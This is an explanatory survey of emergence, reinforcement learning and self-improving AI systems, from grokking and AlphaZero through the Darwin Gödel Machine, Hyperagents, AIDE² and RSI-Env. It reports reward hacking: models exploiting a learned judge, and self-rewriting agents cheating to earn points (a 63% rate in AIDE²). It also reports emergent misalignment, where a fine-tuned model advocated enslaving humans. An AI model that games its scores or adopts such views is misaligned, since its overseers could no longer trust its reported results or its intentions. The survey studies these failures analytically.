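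All of these methods need somebody to name an ability and supply a test for it, but training also produces some behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code. The survey lists further cases in which narrow fine-tuning, or a small amount of bad data, led to broad misbehaviour.

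### What forms inside the network

A rise in test scores doesn't show whether a network has found a general method or collected many special ones. The clearest evidence that a network can switch from special methods to a general one comes from *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In one experiment, the network got nearly all its training problems right within 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. After close to a million steps, it could solve the new ones too.

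In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised them. Later it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by combining their sines and cosines, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The wrapping around needs no separate step, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. This method, which is far more compact than memorising answers, developed gradually while the score on new sums was still poor. The score jumped when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. The sudden change in behaviour therefore followed a slow change inside the network.

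Changes to training can also shift the timing of grokking, by up to about a hundredfold in the cases Howe describes. The survey reports something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model, whose test scores kept improving long after its training loss had levelled off. The model went through the change at different times for different kinds of data, which may be one reason the overall curve looks smooth.

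The best-known example of a network building an internal model involves the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read from the network's internal activity which squares were empty and which player's discs were on the others. When they altered this activity to change a disc, the network's predicted moves generally changed to match the altered board. Nobody had trained the network to represent the board, but doing so helps it predict legal moves.

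Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a possible case of emergence, because the board summarises a long list of moves and might pass the coarse-graining test. But they consider the evidence that the network relies on the board weak, and they cite a later analysis which found that the network works out the board with a large "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic covers a particular situation, such as a move on one square when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A network can summarise the board accurately this way, but it takes far more steps than a person, who would use one rule for the entire board. The two kinds of model in the rule 54 experiments differed similarly, as one apparently applied the rule while the other relied on a growing stock of facts about its patterns.

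More recent work has found something closer to a general rule in ordinary language models. The survey describes a study in which Yang and colleagues had models with 2 to 72 billion parameters continue patterns such as ABA, where the first and third words are the same. Some early attention heads replaced the words with their roles, A or B, later heads continued the pattern of roles, and others turned the resulting role back into a word. A simple decoder could read the roles with over 98% accuracy, even for words it had not encountered. Four versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, had no heads that reliably replaced words with roles, and they did poorly on the task.

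### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models show at best emergent capability. They considered emergent intelligence, which means doing more with less, unproven. High scores alone cannot refute this conclusion, but some findings are relevant to parts of it.

It is unclear whether the models' abilities are general or rely on memorised examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Wang and colleagues, who compared the answers of Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. Larger models' answers followed these frequencies more closely on trivia questions but less closely on translation and maths problems, so enlarging the models seems to have done more for those problems than add stored answers. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation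 for those tasks, but a network could also produce new answers by using a great many shortcuts rather than a general method.

The complaint about size also has a partial answer, because a trained model can be made much smaller and still work well. Ma and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, compressed language models to about a tenth of their size with almost no loss of performance. One compressed 7-billion-parameter model scored 55% on a set of science questions, compared with 45% for a 1-billion-parameter model that took up about as much space. But these results also fit the description of such models as hugely overparameterised, and developers still had to train the large model first.

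These results don't establish whether the models think in compact concepts. The clock arithmetic and the ABA patterns show only that networks can form them on small tasks. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. Better chips or a smaller network can make a model cheaper to run without making its ideas any simpler.

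Krakauer and colleagues also mention an experiment that suggests a more direct test. Monkeys and people can both learn, by trial and error, which symbols go together in two different contexts, and afterwards their brain activity represents the two contexts in an orderly way. People can also acquire this pattern within minutes when someone explains the task. Instructions clearly change what language models do, but Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown an instruction producing a new compact structure of this kind inside a model.

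## Learning from rules and a score alone

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it is hard to tell how much of an ability came from them. AlphaZero, the chess program that Finzi and colleagues presented as a puzzle, avoids this problem because it learned without human games. It started with random weights, the rules of a game and a way to score the result, and within hours it played chess better than any person.

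### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move. The other, the value, estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, a search tries out continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to high values, and moves it has rarely tried.
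2. The program plays a move, and is more likely to pick one that the search tried often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its values move closer to the actual results.

For each position, the last step reduces

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …),

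plus a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the network's value and z is the actual result. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the search's attempts that began with that move. The second part is the same kind of penalty that language models train on, but the target comes from the search instead of from human text.

Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to taking a pawn and 30% to castling. The search follows the capture a few moves further and finds that it loses a knight, so it uses only 15% of its attempts on the capture and 75% on castling. After training on these percentages, the network gives castling a higher probability before any search begins. The next search can concentrate on what happens after castling, so it will usually choose better than the last one did. The network therefore improves by learning to match the slightly better choices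 it makes with the help of search.

The search relies on the network's estimates of positions, so it could also magnify the network's mistakes. The results of the games limit this risk. Near the end of a game, the search can often reach checkmate, where the score comes from the rules instead of the network. The network can learn to judge late positions first, and then the earlier positions that lead to them.

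AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its training games. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

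People supplied the rules, the way to encode the board, the design of the network and the search method. The same settings worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own trained network. Each game also limits how much a program can improve, because a program that already plays perfectly has nothing left to learn. In chess, experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

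### Agents that set problems for each other

An opponent that improves also changes the problem a player has to solve. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. At each step, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while seekers received the opposite score. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

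After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Only 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. The researchers expected the progression to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

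The researchers did not program the tool use or set it as a goal, and they did not predict the box riding. Still, they had supplied the objects, the physics, the ability to lock things and a preparation period for the hiders. Fewer strategies appeared when they varied the arena less from game to game. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned some new tasks faster than untrained agents, but Baker and colleagues found that the differences were not large.

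### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language models can also learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, if a program can check their answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far this goes with a model called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company started with a "base model" that had learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually train such a model to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage.

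R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question. For maths problems, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for programming problems it ran the code on a set of tests. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Responses earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

The training method, GRPO, compares the answers to the same question with each other. Each answer gets a score of

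(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, right answers score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes all the tokens in a right answer more likely and those in a wrong answer less likely, without anyone having to identify which step made an answer right or wrong.

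On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one example, it stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again.

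DeepSeek had not shown the model examples of any of this during reinforcement learning, but the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers also intervened at step 8,200 by doubling the maximum response length, and accuracy and response length both jumped then. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, faults that the reward did not correct.

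### Whether reinforcement adds abilities

Guo and colleagues write that the base model could already produce plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. If reinforcement learning does only this, it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

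Here is an invented test with two problems, A and B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

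With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions fairly high probability, though they checked this on only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. The base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model got right only after training. But the base model already solved these problems in an average of 23.5% of single attempts, so they were a weak test of whether training can add something new. In a separate experiment, an extra 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in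 reasoning.

Most of the gain from training can also come from changing a few tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose score on AIME problems rose from 10% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

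This shows that the base model could carry out most of the steps, but the trained model may still have learned a lot, even though it supplied few of the tokens. A substituted token changes everything that follows, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's first choice at the same kind of position, most of the later benefit disappeared.

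### Problems the base model never solved

On the other side of the dispute, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, cite ProRL, a study which reported that after long training, a model could solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Because it is hard to know what such a model has already seen in training, they designed a puzzle that let them control the training data and check every step.

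A small transformer first learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters, such as "dff" with "b". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. The researchers limited the length of its solutions so that it couldn't solve the harder problems by applying the rules one at a time. It had to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". Its earlier training contained no combined steps.

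On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect when trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of increasing difficulty, the trained version solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained version also used a shortcut that training had never required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

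Imitating successful attempts worked less well than GRPO. A successful attempt can include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a model that imitates the attempt learns that step too. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts, where invalid steps are more common. The model reliably learned to combine steps only if its training before reinforcement learning had included examples with several reductions in a row.

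Some arithmetic shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a problem needs ten steps of the same kind, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic test to detect. But it can sometimes solve problems that need only one or two such steps, and training on these might raise its success rate to 90% per step. It would then solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning makes a model better at the simple parts of a task until it can complete long chains of reasoning that it could not before.

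When training raises a success rate from one in ten billion to one in three, it seems reasonable to call the result a new ability, even though in one sense training has only made an existing behaviour more likely. The same is true of AlphaZero, whose random network could in principle have played any sequence of legal moves, including a brilliant game. Yue and colleagues are still right that many training runs have done much less than this.

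It is less clear how far models can go by combining skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as new arrangements of the calculation, though some of these remained difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on several kinds of mathematics and found strong gains on individual skills but limited gains on combinations of them. When a problem needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed close to zero.

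A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem so hard that all 16 of its answers are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and every answer scores zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by having a teacher write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit before each of three rounds of training. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it about half a point below. A few outside examples can evidently help a lot, but this method needs a teacher that can supply them.

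### Models that write their own problems

AlphaZero never runs out of suitable opponents because it plays itself. A language model can do something similar by writing its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to work out the program, the input or the output, given the other two. The computer rejects proposals that don't run, are unsafe or give different results each time.

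The problems also need to be the right difficulty. OPT-Zero, a system from *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), has the model attempt each new problem several times and keeps only the problems the model solves on some attempts but not all. This suits GRPO, because the model learns little from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong.

Researchers call such methods "zero-data", but they start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. They also depend heavily on checking what the model produces. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which a model had to predict what its own programs would print. The researchers ran the proposed programs to decide which ones to train on. When they stopped doing this, training collapsed and did not recover, whatever reward they used.

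Another system, R-Zero, has no outside check and relies on how well the model's answers agree with each other, but a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's progress stalls early, and suggests that this reflects a difference between language and games. The rules of chess guarantee that every position AlphaZero reaches is valid, whereas a question in ordinary language can be vague, trivial or impossible to answer.

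A good check on the answers does not ensure that the problems are worth solving. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), models rewarded for writing difficult problems eventually produce artificially complicated ones that teach nothing useful. AlphaZero avoids this because its opponent can make the game harder only by playing well.

### Learning rules found by search

In all these systems, people wrote the learning rule and kept it fixed, but a computer can also search for the rule. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers, and all three parts started empty. The search scored programs by how accurately they learned to classify small images, and copied the better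 ones with random changes. It rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several known refinements.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule found through a more directed search. Human-designed rules normally specify what an agent should predict, such as its future score, and how it should then change its behaviour. In DiscoRL, a second network sets targets for the agent's behaviour and for some extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The researchers had many agents learn different games under this rule and adjusted the second network to raise the agents' scores. The resulting rule did better than the leading human-designed rules on the 57 Atari games used in the search, and it also worked well on other games.

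DiscoRL did not discover its own successor, because a rule written by people trained the second network throughout. Agents that edit their own code come closer to closing that loop. People also made many of the other choices in advance, as they did in the earlier systems:

| System | Starting point | What people fixed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Rules, network design, search method | Result of the game |
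| Hide-and-seek | Random weights | Physics, objects, possible actions | Whether seekers can see hiders |
| R1-Zero | Trained language model | Questions, layout of responses | Correct answers, code tests and format |
| Absolute Zero | Trained language model | Types of problem, programming language | Running the code |
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | Operations, three-part structure, tasks | Accuracy on images |
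| DiscoRL | Untrained rule network | Form of the rule, games, outer learning rule | Game scores |

### Why the score matters so much

Each system in the table has a score that a computer can calculate quickly. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. A person who spent one minute marking each answer would need more than 40 working years. AlphaZero needed far more feedback, but determining who won a game of chess takes almost no computation.

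The score must also be hard to exploit, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of wrong answer once in a thousand attempts, and the judge always gives it full marks. This flaw hardly affects the results before training. But if real attempts to solve the problem often fail, training will make the wrong answer more common until it replaces them. DeepSeek therefore avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek needed a learned judge for general requests, such as writing, because no simple program can check the quality of the responses. It used that judge in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

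In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger where the feedback is more reliable, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable source of feedback, followed by running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. A reliable score is not always enough. They describe a study by Lin in which models learning to program were rewarded only for code that worked, yet their success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

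## Programs that rewrite themselves

Unlike DiscoRL, a program that can edit its own code could also change the rule that runs its search for improvements. Giving a program access to its own code is easy, but to make useful edits it also needs a way to tell whether an edit is an improvement, which is much harder to provide.

### A program that prints itself

It may seem impossible for a program to print its own code, because the code would have to contain the text it prints, which includes the code. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

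```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The second prints the template, replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of the template. The symbol `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single `%`. The program uses one piece of text twice, as a pattern to follow and as material to copy, just as von Neumann's machine uses its description.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the second recursion theorem. For any procedure f that turns programs into programs and always finishes, there is a program e that does exactly what f(e) does. For example, if f turns each program x into a program that prints the length of x, then e prints its own length. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it already had a copy of its own code.

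Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-modifying program in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, but the theorem does not make the modified version any better. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every edit, whether the edit is an improvement, because it would have to determine whether the edited program ever finishes, a problem Turing proved unsolvable.

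Real systems rarely need Kleene's theorem, because a program can simply open the file that contains its code. They do need a verifier.

### Rewriting only after a proof

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as code that it could change and test. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the program depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

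Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, proposed replacing the user's judgement with mathematical proof. His *Goedel Machines*, first published in 2003, describes a machine named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever its designers know about its environment. It also has a utility function, which scores how well things go for it in future.
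2. While it works on its ordinary tasks, a proof searcher systematically tries out proofs.
3. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now will give higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
4. If it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which can overwrite any part of the software.

If the machine carries on as before, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that it should switch now therefore already accounts for later rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, he adds that this holds even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher. But the rewrites are optimal only according to the machine's axioms and utility function, and the machine will never make an improvement that it cannot prove from those axioms.

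Useful proofs exist for some kinds of change. Suppose a program sorts a list by inserting each item into its place among the earlier ones. In the worst case, this takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges shorter sorted lists, needs at most about 20 million and gives the same result. Both facts can be proved from the code without knowing what the list contains.

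Most changes to an AI agent are hard to prove beneficial. For example, whether a code search tool helps depends on how the agent's language model responds to it and on which tasks come up. A tool designed for one setting may make the agent perform worse in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms that describe how billions of trained weights behave on tasks nobody has seen yet. Better theorem provers would not supply those axioms, so they would probably not be enough to make the Gödel machine practical.

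Schmidhuber had also worked on a method that did not require proofs in the 1990s. His "success-story algorithm" let a system modify itself and then undid the changes that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward. Recent systems also rely on trial and error, but they get much better proposed changes from language models. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier programs had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, whereas a language model can propose changes that are likely to make sense.

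### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models need ordinary software around them to act as agents. This software, called a scaffold, consists of code, prompts and tools. It might let the model open files, for example, or tell it to test its work before finishing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds and then take a test.

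They began with a single agent, based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Each of the 80 rounds then had five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
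4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first step favours agents that have high scores and few working children. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

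where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. A much weaker agent, which solves 20% and has no children, still gets about 0.05, so the system will sometimes return to it.

The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real problems in the code of open-source projects so that a set of tests passes. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

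The researchers also tried removing parts of the method. This table gives the best agent's score on the tasks used in each search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest working one | 23% | 14% |

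The archive mattered most, because without it one bad change made every later change harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their own parents, much as some routes to EQU in Avida included harmful mutations.

Recursion mattered less, since SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 points, nearly two thirds of the full system's gain, when the starting agent made all the changes. The other 11 points suggest that better agents also made better changes. Consistent with this, 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made all the changes. But a SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the researchers reported repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, so the exact size of the performance difference is uncertain.

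The agents added tools for viewing specific lines of a file and replacing specific text. They also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and using another call to a language model to choose the best one. No programmer wrote these features for the agents, but programmers had long used similar ones, and the language model had probably learned about them in training. Making several attempts uses more computing power per task, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing power rather than from better methods.

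The test tasks guided the search, so the agents could have become good specifically at those tasks. The step that proposed improvements even had access to the hidden tests for the tasks it examined, although it was instructed to propose general improvements. Results on other tasks and models are therefore better evidence of general improvement. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini transferred less well. When the researchers replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point.

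An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to which agent should have children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system from Schmidhuber's group, instead estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks but its descendants solve about 35%, while agent B solves 30% and its descendants solve 45%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, even though A's own score is higher. This addresses recursive self-improvement more directly, because it rewards agents for how well their descendants perform.

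### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at its tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is reasonable for programming tasks, since an agent modifies itself by editing its own code. But learning to write better poems doesn't teach an agent to edit code. The step that proposes improvements, which people wrote, also stays the same throughout because the agents cannot edit it.

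*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with access to earlier versions and their results.

In the main experiment, the system worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds. One was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write a reward function, a piece of code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that it can learn from trial and error. The agents practised on walking forwards, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect for paper review:

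| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The starting program scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.71 makes the improvement look larger than it was. Even accepting or rejecting papers at random would get some right. An existing reviewer program written by people scored 0.63, which is a fairer baseline. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but no one adapted the hyperagent method to the tasks.

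In the robot test, the hyperagents' reward functions almost always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often taught it only to stand tall.

The meta agents added ways to track their own progress. One stored notes on which versions had worked and why. It recorded, for instance, that version 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, and that a later correction had gone too far, so that version 66 accepted 94% of papers. It then planned stricter rules.

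To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They prevented further changes to the meta agents and let each produce up to 50 new task agents. The meta agents that had developed on papers and robots raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the starting meta agent typically made no progress. Moving only the developed meta agent to the new task gave 0.62, while moving only the task agent gave 0.10, so almost all of the benefit came from the procedure for making changes.

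This is the best evidence in these experiments that a system improved its ability to improve. But here too the starting agent scored zero because of its answer format, so the starting meta agent may mainly have lacked a way to find and fix that problem. Developing on other tasks gave meta agents a head start, but when the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with this earlier experience reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference.

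In a separate experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for picking parents. It started with random choice and repeatedly arrived at known methods for balancing good agents against untried ones. The average score with its rewritten rules was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule, but none of these differences was significant either.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest this may have happened because the tasks and scoring were fixed, and say that their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating improvement.

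### AIDE² and the problem of gaming

In July 2026 the company Weco AI announced AIDE², which applies the same idea to machine-learning research. The company's original agent, AIDE, writes a program, tests it and then works on the more promising versions. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes AIDE² as adding an outer loop that rewrites this agent. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system ran for eight days without human help, went through seven versions and ended up with a better scaffold than one that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

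Weco called this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine came a year earlier, so the claim depends on a narrow definition. An outer loop that improves an inner agent also isn't necessarily recursive. The inner agent gets better at research, but this helps with the next rewrite only if the improved agent, or something it discovers, becomes part of the outer loop.

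Systems that rewrite themselves have also cheated by earning points without doing the intended task. An archive can make this worse, because an agent that cheats successfully looks like a good parent. Weco's outer loop therefore used a score that the inner agent could not see. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the inner agent's rate of cheating fell from 63% to 34%, though nobody had told it to cheat less. Tricks that raised only the visible score presumably no longer helped. A rate of 34% is still high, and an outer loop that runs long enough could also start to exploit flaws in the hidden score.

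### One agent in charge of its own model and scaffold

The systems so far changed only code and prompts, not the language model's weights. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent change the weights too. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and a very simple scaffold. The agent could edit the scaffold, write training data and use a service to train the model. Each new version took over from the last, with access to its files and notes, for up to ten three-hour rounds.

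A separate controller checked that a new version ran, but did not require it to be better. In most runs, the agent did not know which benchmarks the researchers would use, so it had to write its own tests. One run left the goal open, and others asked for better reasoning, tool use or knowledge. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2026 (school mathematics), Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions):

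| Goal | What changed | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | Scaffold | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | Scaffold and weights | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Tool use | Scaffold | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | Scaffold and weights | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

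With an open goal, the agent gained 8 points on GPQA Diamond through a single change to the scaffold, without any change to its weights. It spent the rest of its 29 hours testing and analysing failures, but never produced another accepted version.

The knowledge run comes closer to recursion. A change to the scaffold raised the SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its model, which raised the score to 88%. But the GPQA Diamond score fell 12 points in the same run.

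Every run in the table ended with a lower score on at least one benchmark, even though the instructions asked the agent to preserve its other abilities. Some changes are small. The open run gained one problem out of 30 on AIME and lost three tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench. The table also shows only one run for each goal. But the losses of 5 points on SimpleQA and 12 on GPQA Diamond are harder to dismiss, and they show what can happen when the verifier checks only whether a new version works.

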